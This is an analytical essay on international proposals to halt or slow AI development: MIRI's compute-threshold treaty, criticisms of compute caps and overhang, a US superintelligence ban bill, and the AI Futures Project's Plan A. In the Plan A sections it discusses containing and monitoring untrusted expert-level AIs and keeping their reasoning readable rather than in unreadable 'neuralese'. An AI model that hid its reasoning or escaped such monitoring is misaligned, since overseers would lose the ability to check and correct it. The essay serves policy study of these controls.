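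A country might refuse a cut that outlawed a project its companies had already paid for, or that forced its universities to hand over their chips. It might also refuse if it suspected that its rival had invented the emergency. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could reissue the cut on the thirty-first day. It is also unclear whether a member could use its general veto over the technical body before the thirty days are up.

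Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a strength because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits. It does protect against a vote to raise them, but as in Miotti's draft treaty, deadlock favours whoever wants weaker limits. The drafters could correct this by reversing the default, so that an emergency cut stays in force until both countries agree to lift it.

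The draft treaty on the book's website gives the decision to a council of 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. If they can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six states could confirm a cut that the United States and China both opposed. This prevents stalling, but it is hard to imagine either country accepting it. In the later draft, Scher and colleagues deliberately match the decision-making to the balance of power and argue that an agreement with fewer vetoes is easier to adapt.

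The technical body also has to notice when a cut is needed. Article XIII lets it test models from declared runs, and Scher and colleagues hope that these tests will help it keep up with any progress despite the ban. But the whitelist limits declared runs to approved techniques, so tests of the resulting models would reveal little about a method developed in secret. The technical body would depend on intelligence, informants and researchers who report accidental discoveries to learn about such methods.

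### The gambles behind the thresholds

MIRI acknowledges that little is known about how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model. Developers can predict how a model's loss will fall as they add compute, but to set a safe FLOP limit from that prediction, regulators would need to know which abilities correspond to which loss. Algorithms and data would also have to stay the same, and both are now improving. MIRI thinks such forecasts might become reliable after a halt had stopped that progress.

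So the thresholds depend on two uncertain assumptions, as MIRI acknowledges. The first is that nobody can build a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available before the agreement. The second is that nobody can build one with 10^22 FLOP and whatever methods people develop illegally afterwards. MIRI notes that hidden clusters would be a danger even if both assumptions were correct.

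MIRI argues for low limits out of caution. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. Current models may also be close to some dangerous abilities, including doing AI research on their own. Higher limits would be easier to enforce, but MIRI gave this little weight.

The bet on 10^22 FLOP is harder to assess because it depends on inventions that do not exist yet. A reader of MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 can perform that many operations in a little over a day. If the reader is right, no limit on compute would help for long, and the reader advised building a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing one.

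The longer the agreement is delayed, the more likely it is that a threshold of 10^24 FLOP will be too high. The whitelist would allow any method that exists when the agreement takes effect, including those developed during the delay. MIRI expected a delay of one to two years and cited this as a reason for a low threshold. It also wrote that recent data showed algorithmic efficiency improving "much faster" than threefold a year, but gave no new figure.

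MIRI based its numbers on the algorithms of mid-2025. In the roughly sixteen months from August 2025 to December 2026, threefold yearly progress would have made training 4.3 times more efficient, and tenfold progress about 22 times. A run at the Strict Threshold would now be equivalent to between 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 terms. The lower figure would match the compute of DeepSeek-R1, one of the near-frontier models that Scher and colleagues use for comparison, and the higher would be about five times as much.

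The threshold may still be low enough to prevent superintelligence, since MIRI did not consider the frontier models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense, and several of those used more than 10^25 FLOP. But it no longer keeps new models clearly below the 2025 frontier. After another year of tenfold progress, a legal training run would be equivalent to one of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which is more than developers used for most of the models that MIRI judged safe.

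The conference paper that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 keeps the earlier training thresholds, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and the estimates of threefold yearly progress and a 7.2-fold gain from the transformer. It still describes DeepSeek-R1 as a near-frontier model "of today". MIRI also left the thresholds unchanged in its May 2026 summary, including the 10^23 FLOP cap on post-training. Conference papers are usually finished months before they appear, so the July paper may not reflect a fresh judgement that the numbers are still right.

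To make the Strict Threshold as strict as it was in August 2025, negotiators would have to lower it to about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP if algorithmic efficiency has improved threefold a year, or to 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP if it has improved tenfold a year. The permitted cluster would shrink to about four H100s in the slower case and to less than one in the faster case.

Even then, the limits would not cover the models that developers trained in the meantime. The agreement lets people keep running existing models, and Scher and colleagues accepted this partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is out of date, now that leading labs use AI for a growing share of their research. If existing models can discover better algorithms, governments would have to supervise how people use them as well as what new models people train.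 Scher and colleagues warn that controls on use would be more invasive than anything in their draft.

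## The case against relying on compute caps

To keep a compute limit effective, governments have to lower it regularly or, as MIRI proposes, restrict research as well. Some critics would rather regulate something else, arguing that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do and becomes a worse one every year. A separate objection, known as overhang, is that a cap only delays progress, which then arrives all at once when the cap ends or someone breaks it.

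Most critics of compute as a measure were writing about laws that require testing and reporting. Their arguments apply to a ban too, though not always with the same force.

### Compute as a guide to capability

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued early against relying on compute thresholds, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes thresholds written into law "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler also consider compute a crude proxy. A crude proxy can be useful if its errors stay about the same size, but Hooker thinks the relationship keeps shifting, so a threshold that suits today's models will soon be wrong.

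*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a post from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that regulators will want to raise a fixed threshold because it will cover more small companies as compute gets cheaper. (Kumar and Manning expect 81 models above even 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.) But a higher threshold would miss small models as capable as the large ones of a year or two earlier. The post's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023 with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

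Parameter counts exaggerate the change, because GPT-4 used only some of its parameters for each token, and developers often train small models on far more text. Benchmarks also measure only part of what a model can do. Still, the example is a problem for a compute-based ban. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reports that leading models in early 2025 seemed to use around 15 trillion training tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below MIRI's Strict Threshold.

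### Capability gained after training

OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, gave critics of compute caps another argument. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train them to reason through a problem before answering, and they tend to do better with more time to reason. The extra computation happens at inference, when someone runs the finished model, so it doesn't count towards a limit on training compute. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at the next generation of frontier models, Hyperdimensional wrote that the bill would probably not have covered o1-preview or o1-mini.

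A simple way to use inference compute is to let a model try a problem many times and keep the best answer. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in fifty attempts. The extra attempts use very little compute compared with training. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so fifty attempts of 10,000 tokens each use around 4 × 10^16 FLOP, one part in 25 million of the training compute.

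This works only if someone can recognise the right answer, for example by running a program or checking a proof. It also helps little when the model has almost no chance of solving the problem. But it shows why the same model can give two people quite different capabilities, depending on how many chips they can run it on.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* names distillation and fine-tuning as two more ways to build on an existing model with little compute. Under a ban, distillation into smaller models would mostly spread existing capability, because nobody could lawfully train a stronger model to distill from. Fine-tuning can add new abilities, and typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 1 percent is 10^23 FLOP, which is the cap on further training in MIRI's draft. The draft would therefore permit ordinary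 fine-tuning of many models from the 2025 frontier.

Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to count. The model writes many attempts, and the training process then adjusts its parameters according to which attempts succeeded. Writing the attempts is inference, so a rule that counts only the compute used to adjust the parameters could miss most of the total.

Caputo argues that laws written for an era of ever-larger pretraining runs (the initial training on a huge body of text) will stop fitting the technology. The EU defines its threshold by the cumulative compute used for a model's training, and lawyers would have to stretch that phrase to cover reasoning at inference. Caputo also expects that if pretraining hits a ceiling, more companies will reach the frontier and regulators will no longer be able to watch just a few. The evidence for a ceiling was thin, mainly press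 reports and researchers' predictions from late 2024, and pretraining has kept improving since. But even without a ceiling, a limit on training compute works less well if developers can make models more capable in other ways.

### What the critics would use instead

Newsom questioned SB 1047's threshold by asking whether the state should assess a system's actual risks regardless of its cost and the number of computations behind it. The obvious alternative is to test what models can do. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper, finds no agreement among researchers on whether to use compute thresholds, avoid them, or combine them with closer measures of risk. It raises the possibility of a threshold based on both compute and test results. It also considers statistics on how people use a released model, which may reflect risk well but can be hard to collect.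 Usage statistics would also arrive too late for a ban on making the model.

Caputo would require more transparency from developers and monitor other inputs, including data, inference compute and new algorithms. Monitoring algorithms closely would take a government part of the way towards MIRI's position, because the government would have to know what researchers were discovering.

Governments could also regulate companies instead of models, for example by licensing every firm that builds advanced AI. The rules would then cover everything the company does, whether it improves its models with more compute, better algorithms or longer reasoning. This approach works well when a few large firms do all the dangerous work, but less well over a long ban, because rising efficiency lets smaller and less visible groups do the same work.

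Hyperdimensional goes further and advises governments to assume that they do not control AI development. The post warns that trying to control it may drive it underground, as in the war on drugs, and recommends that governments build institutions that can keep order in a world with powerful AI. This is a coherent position for someone who expects society to adapt, but someone who expects superintelligence to escape human control would be giving up the only protection they think would work.

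### The 2026 bill to ban superintelligence

US lawmakers have drafted a ban that depends largely on capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence in two ways: systems that outperform humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, and systems that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

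The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of such a characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it, and another is the capacity to hack into computers.

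Better algorithms do not weaken this kind of rule. A system that can automate AI research is illegal whether its developer used 10^26 FLOP or 10^22. According to the sponsors' summary, the rule would also cover systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. That helps with abilities added by fine-tuning, although testers would have to guess which modifications people might try.

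Deciding which systems have the traits is difficult. Reason argues that the bill would ban frontier models already in use, because its sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its research. A court would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. A ban this broad would go beyond MIRI's draft, which lets people keep running existing models, though some supporters of a halt might welcome it.

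A developer also can't be sure before training that a model will lack all six traits. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, according to *Reason*, and Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison. A cautious company would have to stop well short of the legal limit without knowing exactly where it was.

The bill also sets a compute threshold, immediately pausing work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would fall below the threshold in about two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and in one year if it improves tenfold. The ban on precursors would still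 apply to the smaller models, but someone would have to find and test them.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support such a bill. According to Reason, the current bill uses the term once and never defines it, so a narrower version would still need a workable test for recursive self-improvement.

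### Why regulators still need a cheap filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that governments can't test everything. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a response to Newsom's veto, proposes that regulators use compute to choose which models to test, and restrict a model only if the tests find a danger. Without the compute filter, every startup would have to pay for expensive tests on models that almost certainly pose no risk. Other filters, such as spending or the number of users, track performance less well than compute, and many are available only after a model is released.

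Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because the two work together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide pause, rejects tests as the main trigger because they can't account for every risk. It would instead use a broad set of tests to recalibrate the compute limit.

This is a good defence of compute as a filter, but a weaker one of compute as the basis for a ban. Transformer itself says it would be foolish to use compute alone to decide whether a company may release a model. Supporters of a halt can answer that blocking a harmless large model is a much smaller mistake than allowing a catastrophic one. That justifies setting a low limit and accepting many false alarms, but it doesn't help with dangerous models that fall below the limit, which Hooker's argument gives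 reason to expect.

Transformer suggests dealing with o1-style models by counting the compute used in reinforcement learning, or even in inference. Reinforcement learning compute is fairly easy to count, since the developer uses it before release. Inference compute is harder to count because it depends on how many people later run the model and for how long.

Hyperdimensional suggests that developers could hide a large run by splitting it among several data centres, though it admits that nobody knows how far the technique can go. Transformer considers it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and lie to the government about it. A low limit also weakens this reply, because a run at 10^24 FLOP costs only around a million dollars, so many more people could afford to try.

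### Overhang

The other main objection is that a cap could create an overhang, which would be a problem even if compute measured capability perfectly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, especially by scaling up training compute. If chips and algorithms keep improving while a cap limits training runs, then once the cap ends, developers might train in a few months the models they would otherwise have built over several years.

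Some critics of compute caps think a sudden jump in capabilities is more dangerous than steady progress. Researchers learn most about dangerous systems from models that are nearly dangerous, and a jump leaves less time to study those models. It also gives governments, auditors and the public less time to adapt. But a cap gives alignment researchers extra years before the jump, and the value of those years depends partly on whether researchers can make progress with weaker models.

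AI Impacts uses two simple models to describe what happens when a cap ends. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a three-year cap leaves developers permanently three years behind where they would have been without it. In the other, they catch up immediately.

Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^26 FLOP, and that without a cap this would grow fourfold a year. Governments cap runs at 10^26 FLOP for three years and then lift the cap. If growth resumes at the old rate, the largest run is still about 10^26 FLOP when the cap ends and 4 × 10^26 a year later. If developers instead catch up to the old trend as soon as the cap ends, the largest run jumps 64-fold to 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

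Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Under a fixed cap, developers use each improvement as it arrives, so the gains don't build up. If governments cut the cap to a third of its level each year to hold capability steady, the gains build up unused.

| Policy for three years | Largest legal run at the end | Its effective compute | Jump if developers catch up at once |
|---|---|---|---|
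| Fixed cap | 10^26 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 64-fold |
| Limit cut threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 1,728-fold |

A limit that holds capability down more effectively leaves a larger overhang. The figure for the fixed cap may also be too low, because some new methods give their full benefit only in training runs larger than the cap allows.

AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models. Developers learn from each large run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a lab that had done one of 10^27 the year before. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment and talent, and provides tools that speed up research. A cap would interrupt much of this, making a full recovery less likely. But labs would keep their existing tools, and if those were good enough to discover better algorithms, research could continue quickly under the cap.

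### Whether a cap encourages efficiency research

A cap could also give labs more reason to work on algorithms. If nobody may train a larger model, a lab can get ahead only by using its compute better.

AI Impacts doubts that this effect is large. Staff who build huge training runs may not be much use in algorithms research, and a lack of money was probably not what held that research back. Labs already had good reason to make faster algorithmic progress if they easily could. Some improvements also depend on scale, because researchers find them through large runs or because they help only in such runs. A cap might even slow the research if it left scientists short of chips for experiments.

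AI Impacts acknowledges that these are guesses about how labs work. The incentive matters most if governments act late. Suppose they impose a cap only after AI has put millions of people out of work, when models are nearly able to automate AI research. A small efficiency gain could then be enough to produce a dangerous system under the cap.

### Lifting a cap without a jump

An overhang does no harm while a cap holds. AI Impacts therefore advises governments to plan how a cap will end. They could raise the cap gradually, or replace it with safety audits of large training runs, so that developers never get the whole gain at once.

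Governments that lifted a cap gradually would have to choose between faster progress and keeping the controls in place indefinitely. In the example of the fixed cap, if they raised the ceiling fourfold a year, it would rise only as fast as training runs would have grown anyway, and the 64-fold gap would never close. Raising it sixteenfold a year would close the gap in three years, but training compute would grow as much in those three years as it normally would in six.

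A planned exit also requires that governments can choose when the cap ends. AI Impacts lists several ways a cap could end abruptly: a court could strike it down, a new government could repeal it, or a rival's breakthrough could cause a panic. A country could also secretly break an international agreement.

The other reply is to prevent the overhang. AI Impacts points out that policies which slow the spread of ideas or make compute more expensive don't create an overhang. If research and the growth of the chip stock both stopped, the jump in the example would disappear, because developers would have no more chips and no better methods than at the start.

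### What research restrictions leave unsolved

A fixed compute cap on its own becomes ineffective over several years as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, and a cap also gives labs a reason to make it fall faster. MIRI's proposed research ban is aimed at both problems and would reduce them as far as governments could enforce it.

The ban would restrict inference much less. The approved techniques would probably include those behind today's reasoning models, and anyone could keep using models they had already downloaded. The 16-chip limit would restrict how much inference people could do outside declared data centres, but companies could still run existing models inside them on a very large scale without breaking a training limit.

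Hooker's doubt about the link between compute and risk also remains. A research ban could make that link more stable, but it wouldn't show how much compute a dangerous model needs.

Overhang would shrink but not disappear. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, existing runs above 10^26 would exceed it more than a hundredfold on the first day. Companies would keep their chips, so a government that broke the agreement and used a hundred thousand H100s could close that gap within weeks. Methods discovered illegally would make the jump larger, because a breach would let people use them in large runs for the first time.

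Hyperdimensional's warning about driving AI development underground applies more strongly to a compute cap combined with a research ban than to a cap alone. A cap on large runs mainly affects companies with big data centres, whereas a research ban makes some scientific work illegal and gives the people who continue it good reason to hide their results from the inspectors who most need to know about them.

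## The case for a time-limited slowdown

A halt that lasts for decades has to survive changes of government, secret projects and continual improvement in chips and algorithms. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed AI scenarios, doubts that any agreement can, and would use a shorter one to prepare for superintelligence. Its *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes such a slowdown, called Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will follow it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its arrival until the world is ready.

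In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, argues that the work should be finished within a decade or two because treaties break down. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He adds that a country hiding some of its chips will get closer to a dangerous system the more time it has.

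Alexander's other reason is that chips and algorithms keep improving. Once people can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, neither country can be sure the other isn't doing so. He thinks stopping this progress completely could take measures that seem authoritarian or a general economic slowdown. MIRI would ban the research behind it, whereas Alexander would rather get what he wants from the agreement before the progress becomes a pressing problem.

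### From the agreement to the restart

In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and stop large-scale AI research for about six months, much as MIRI proposes. They take control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years to prepare.

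Under the plan, companies start training stronger models again in the early 2030s, with a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. The governments stop raising it around 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then spend about five years working on alignment inside guarded data centres. Nobody knows yet whether the AIs are trustworthy, so the plan relies mainly on containing and watching them.

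If the alignment research succeeds, then in 2040 governments give aligned AIs control over a few critical matters, such as nuclear weapons, and development towards superintelligence restarts. Alexander admits that he made the restart quick partly for the sake of the story. If the aligned AIs needed until 2100 to be sure of their work, he would give them that time.

Scher and colleagues would instead ban all new training above 10^24 FLOP for as long as the halt lasts. Plan A allows far larger runs so that strong models can do safety research and researchers can study models similar to the ones that might become dangerous. If governments had paused AI before the transformer existed, much of the safety work done during the pause might have been useless for today's models.

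### More chips, slower algorithms

Plan A almost reverses the logic of a compute cap by letting compute in monitored data centres grow while trying to hold back algorithmic progress. One of the planners explains in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* that algorithms spread to secret projects and compute does not. A researcher can memorise a better training method and take it anywhere.

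Regulators would therefore try to make larger training runs the main source of progress. Where algorithms did improve, regulators would steer companies towards gains that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or methods that help only at very large scale.

Extra compute also lets developers choose safer methods that are less efficient. Today's reasoning models write out their thoughts in text that people can check. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers, sometimes called "neuralese", might need less compute for the same ability, but its overseers could not read its thoughts. Under Plan A, governments could ban neuralese and let developers make up the lost capability with more chips. A strict compute cap would give developers a reason to prefer neuralese.

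### The chips that inspectors miss

The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records would help trace the rest. The 1.5 percent left unfound is a cautious assumption. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort to hide chips, started a year before the deal, would hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval). In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

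At half their peak speed, 500,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, nearly eight thousand times MIRI's Strict Threshold. The planners tolerate this much because they compare it with the much larger amounts that legal developers would be using by then. They calculate that a secret project would need more than a decade to produce a system capable of rapidly improving itself and giving its owner a decisive advantage.

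In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the project estimates a chance of around 10 percent that a secret effort reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040. Such an effort would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal. The commenter also estimates a chance of about 50 percent that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by 2040.

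In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leading labs are about a year from superintelligence when the pause begins, and a secret project could read nearly all the research published afterwards. A reader of the announcement was baffled that the secret project would still need more than ten years to finish. The reply was that compute is a key driver of progress and the secret project has very little of it.

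That answer works only if algorithms improve slowly. By the erosion formula, a thirtyfold shortage of compute lasts log 30 / log 3, or about 3.1 years, if efficiency triples every year, and about 1.5 years if it grows tenfold every year. The shortage lasts ten years only if efficiency grows by no more than about 1.4-fold a year.

The delay would probably be longer than this simple calculation suggests, because the project would have to go beyond what the labs could do in 2029, its chips would wear out, and some new methods would not leak. But the calculation shows how much the ten-year assumption depends on slower algorithmic progress. Finding 98.5 percent of the chips would not be enough if algorithms kept improving at their historical rate.

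### Publishing the research instead of banning it

MIRI's draft would stop scientists from publishing or teaching banned methods, whereas Plan A would require companies to publish nearly everything. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, calls this "total research transparency". Companies would still train their own models, but the public could see their code, experiments and training methods. Anyone could buy compute in the same data centres and run experiments on unfinished models.

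The models' parameters and some of the training data would stay secret. A cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make it slow to copy a large model. Algorithms take up much less space, so almost all of them would become public immediately.

The main argument for making the evidence public is that regulators would make better decisions. They would have to judge whether a new architecture is too dangerous, or whether a line of safety research is worth the extra capability it brings. At present, most of the experts who know the latest methods work for the companies that regulators would be judging. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could check each decision, and many more alignment researchers could work on the newest models.

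Planned Obsolescence, a blog post by an evaluator at METR, describes problems that secrecy already causes. For a recent report on AI companies, METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk. For months, while companies decided what to redact, only a small group at METR could discuss all the answers. When other experts saw the material, they raised a range of new considerations. This is one evaluator's experience, but it supports the claim that a small body of inspectors working in secret would miss things.

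The drawback is that efficiency gains would reach everyone, including people who break the agreement. The transparency plan compares total openness with two more secretive arrangements and with a shutdown similar to MIRI's. Its leak figures are "very rough" guesses by people who say they are not security experts. The last column gives one contributor's guesses about how much of the information relevant to safety decisions would reach the wider world.

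| Arrangement | Who sees new research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Safety-relevant information made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at secure sites, who release edited reports | 47% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send messages out | 14% | 0% |
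| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No new algorithms | No new models to assess |

The planners choose total transparency because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. By their numbers, the filtered version is a poor compromise because it loses more than half of the public information and still leaks nearly half of the progress. Someone who worries mainly about secret projects would do better to isolate the researchers completely or stop the research.

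Planned Obsolescence concedes that openness would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and much of the United States' lead over China. Readers of the announcement warned that people could use newly published methods to improve powerful models they had already downloaded. The same danger exists under MIRI's draft. Readers also warned that if openness turned out to be a mistake, governments could stop further publication but could not take back what was already public.

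### Whether regulators could slow algorithms enough

Under the transparency plan, openness is also expected to slow research, because a company gains little from a discovery that its rivals can copy at once. But Google's researchers published the transformer freely, and scientists often work for recognition. According to one commenter, a member of the project accepted this objection on a podcast and said the "load-bearing part" of the slowdown must come from regulation.

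It is unclear how strict that regulation would be. The planners speak of heavily limiting algorithmic progress. But in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, they answer the charge that an elite would control research by saying regulators would ban only "egregiously dangerous" directions. Most efficiency gains don't look dangerous, and a regulator who allowed them could hardly hold progress to 1.4-fold a year.

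Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines how this might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter and that the paper leaves out important details. By the time American regulators raise the matter with their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it.

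The commenter doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than half. If efficiency would otherwise triple each year, halving that rate on a logarithmic scale would still let it improve about 1.7-fold a year, and the thirtyfold shortage would last about six years. Plan A therefore seems to need tighter control of ordinary research than it calls for, which would bring it closer to MIRI's position.

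### The danger of adding chips

Plan A builds up a very large overhang because it lets compute grow while holding algorithms back. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson estimates that total compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A violator could also use all the published algorithms that regulators had banned.

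The planners would remedy this by making the chips easy to destroy. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. If either country cheated, the other could destroy its compute. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out such an attack, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of their economies.

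Davidson leans towards the opposite design, in which governments freeze the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. This would leave much less for a violator to exploit, though more of the progress would leak to secret projects. He argues that it also keeps more options open, because governments can add data centres later but would find it very hard to tear down ones that people already depend on. Another commenter on the announcement favours a similar plan and thinks that heavy restrictions on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. So there is a good case for limiting compute and accepting some algorithmic progress, even if the slowdown is meant to be temporary.

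### How much a slowdown might help

One contributor to Plan A has given personal estimates of the chance of a "great future" under different policies.

| Policy | Estimated chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| A ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A and is well run | 95% |
| A ten-year uniform slowdown enforced by harsh compute caps | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

These are the contributor's judgements, not results from a model or data set. They reflect the view that what researchers do during a slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. Five years in which strong AIs help with safety research and developers use safer but less efficient methods might reduce the risk more than ten years at a low level of capability. The uniform slowdown scores worse because its caps make no exception for safety research, on the assumption that regulators can't distinguish it from other AI research.

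The 95 percent chance of a great future applies only if events follow the scenario. The same contributor cites a colleague's estimate of a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades within ten years, and puts the risk from secret projects at about 20 percent. Signing the deal would give a chance as high as 95 percent only if failed deals nearly always ended well, which the planners don't believe.

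The 50 percent is also not an estimate for MIRI's plan, which would last longer and restrict research too. The planners take a full shutdown seriously, and one of them wrote that it might be better than Plan A. They object mainly that it would probably break down eventually. Even so, the contributor thinks a crude compute cap would more than double the chance of a good outcome compared with no slowdown.

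### A method that needs little compute

A way to build superintelligence on modest hardware would undermine all these plans. A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably find one if they can keep sharing ideas freely, and wants legal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge. The critic cites Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects the breakthrough to come from people working with small experimental models. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world could use the method once it was known.

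A member of the project replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to such limits with enough political support. Another commenter asked what secrecy would achieve if Chinese officials worked in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones, as the critic proposed, since both governments would learn of the method and could use it in secret. The critic answered that keeping it from everyone else would still gain some time.

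*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies mainly that such leaps are rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. It adds that there would be more reason to worry if far more effort went into the search under Plan A than before.

Plan A may itself supply that reason. From about 2035, millions of AIs as capable as top human experts would be doing research, including on new and safer kinds of AI. Regulators could monitor their work and forbid some lines of inquiry. But if one of the AIs found a method that worked on a few hundred chips, the rule that makes research public could expose the method before regulators understood it.

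## How fast the compute requirement is falling

Plan A works only if algorithmic efficiency grows about 1.4-fold a year or less. MIRI's draft assumes threefold growth a year, and several of the earlier examples use tenfold. Published measurements cover that range and go well beyond it.

Estimates differ partly because researchers have measured two things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Anyone can estimate it from release dates, test scores and the size of training runs. Frontier progress is the gain in what the best methods achieve at the largest training scale. It is harder to measure because it requires comparing real models with ones that nobody built, such as a model trained with 2020 methods and 2026 amounts of compute.

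### Measurements up to 2023

The first careful measurement came from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained designs that came after AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. They worked mostly from public code and recorded how much compute each design needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a reduction of about 1.7-fold a year. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass.

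The result of even this fairly clean experiment depended on small choices. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes over the data but had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62. If its designers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Minor changes to the training schedule often changed the newer designs' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

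For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, relied mostly on published results. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on standard collections of text, and fitted a formula to them. It starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

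L is the loss, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, and A, B, α and β are constants. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced P and D with "effective" values that grow with the publication date Y, counted from a reference date Y0:

P_eff = P × e^(a(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

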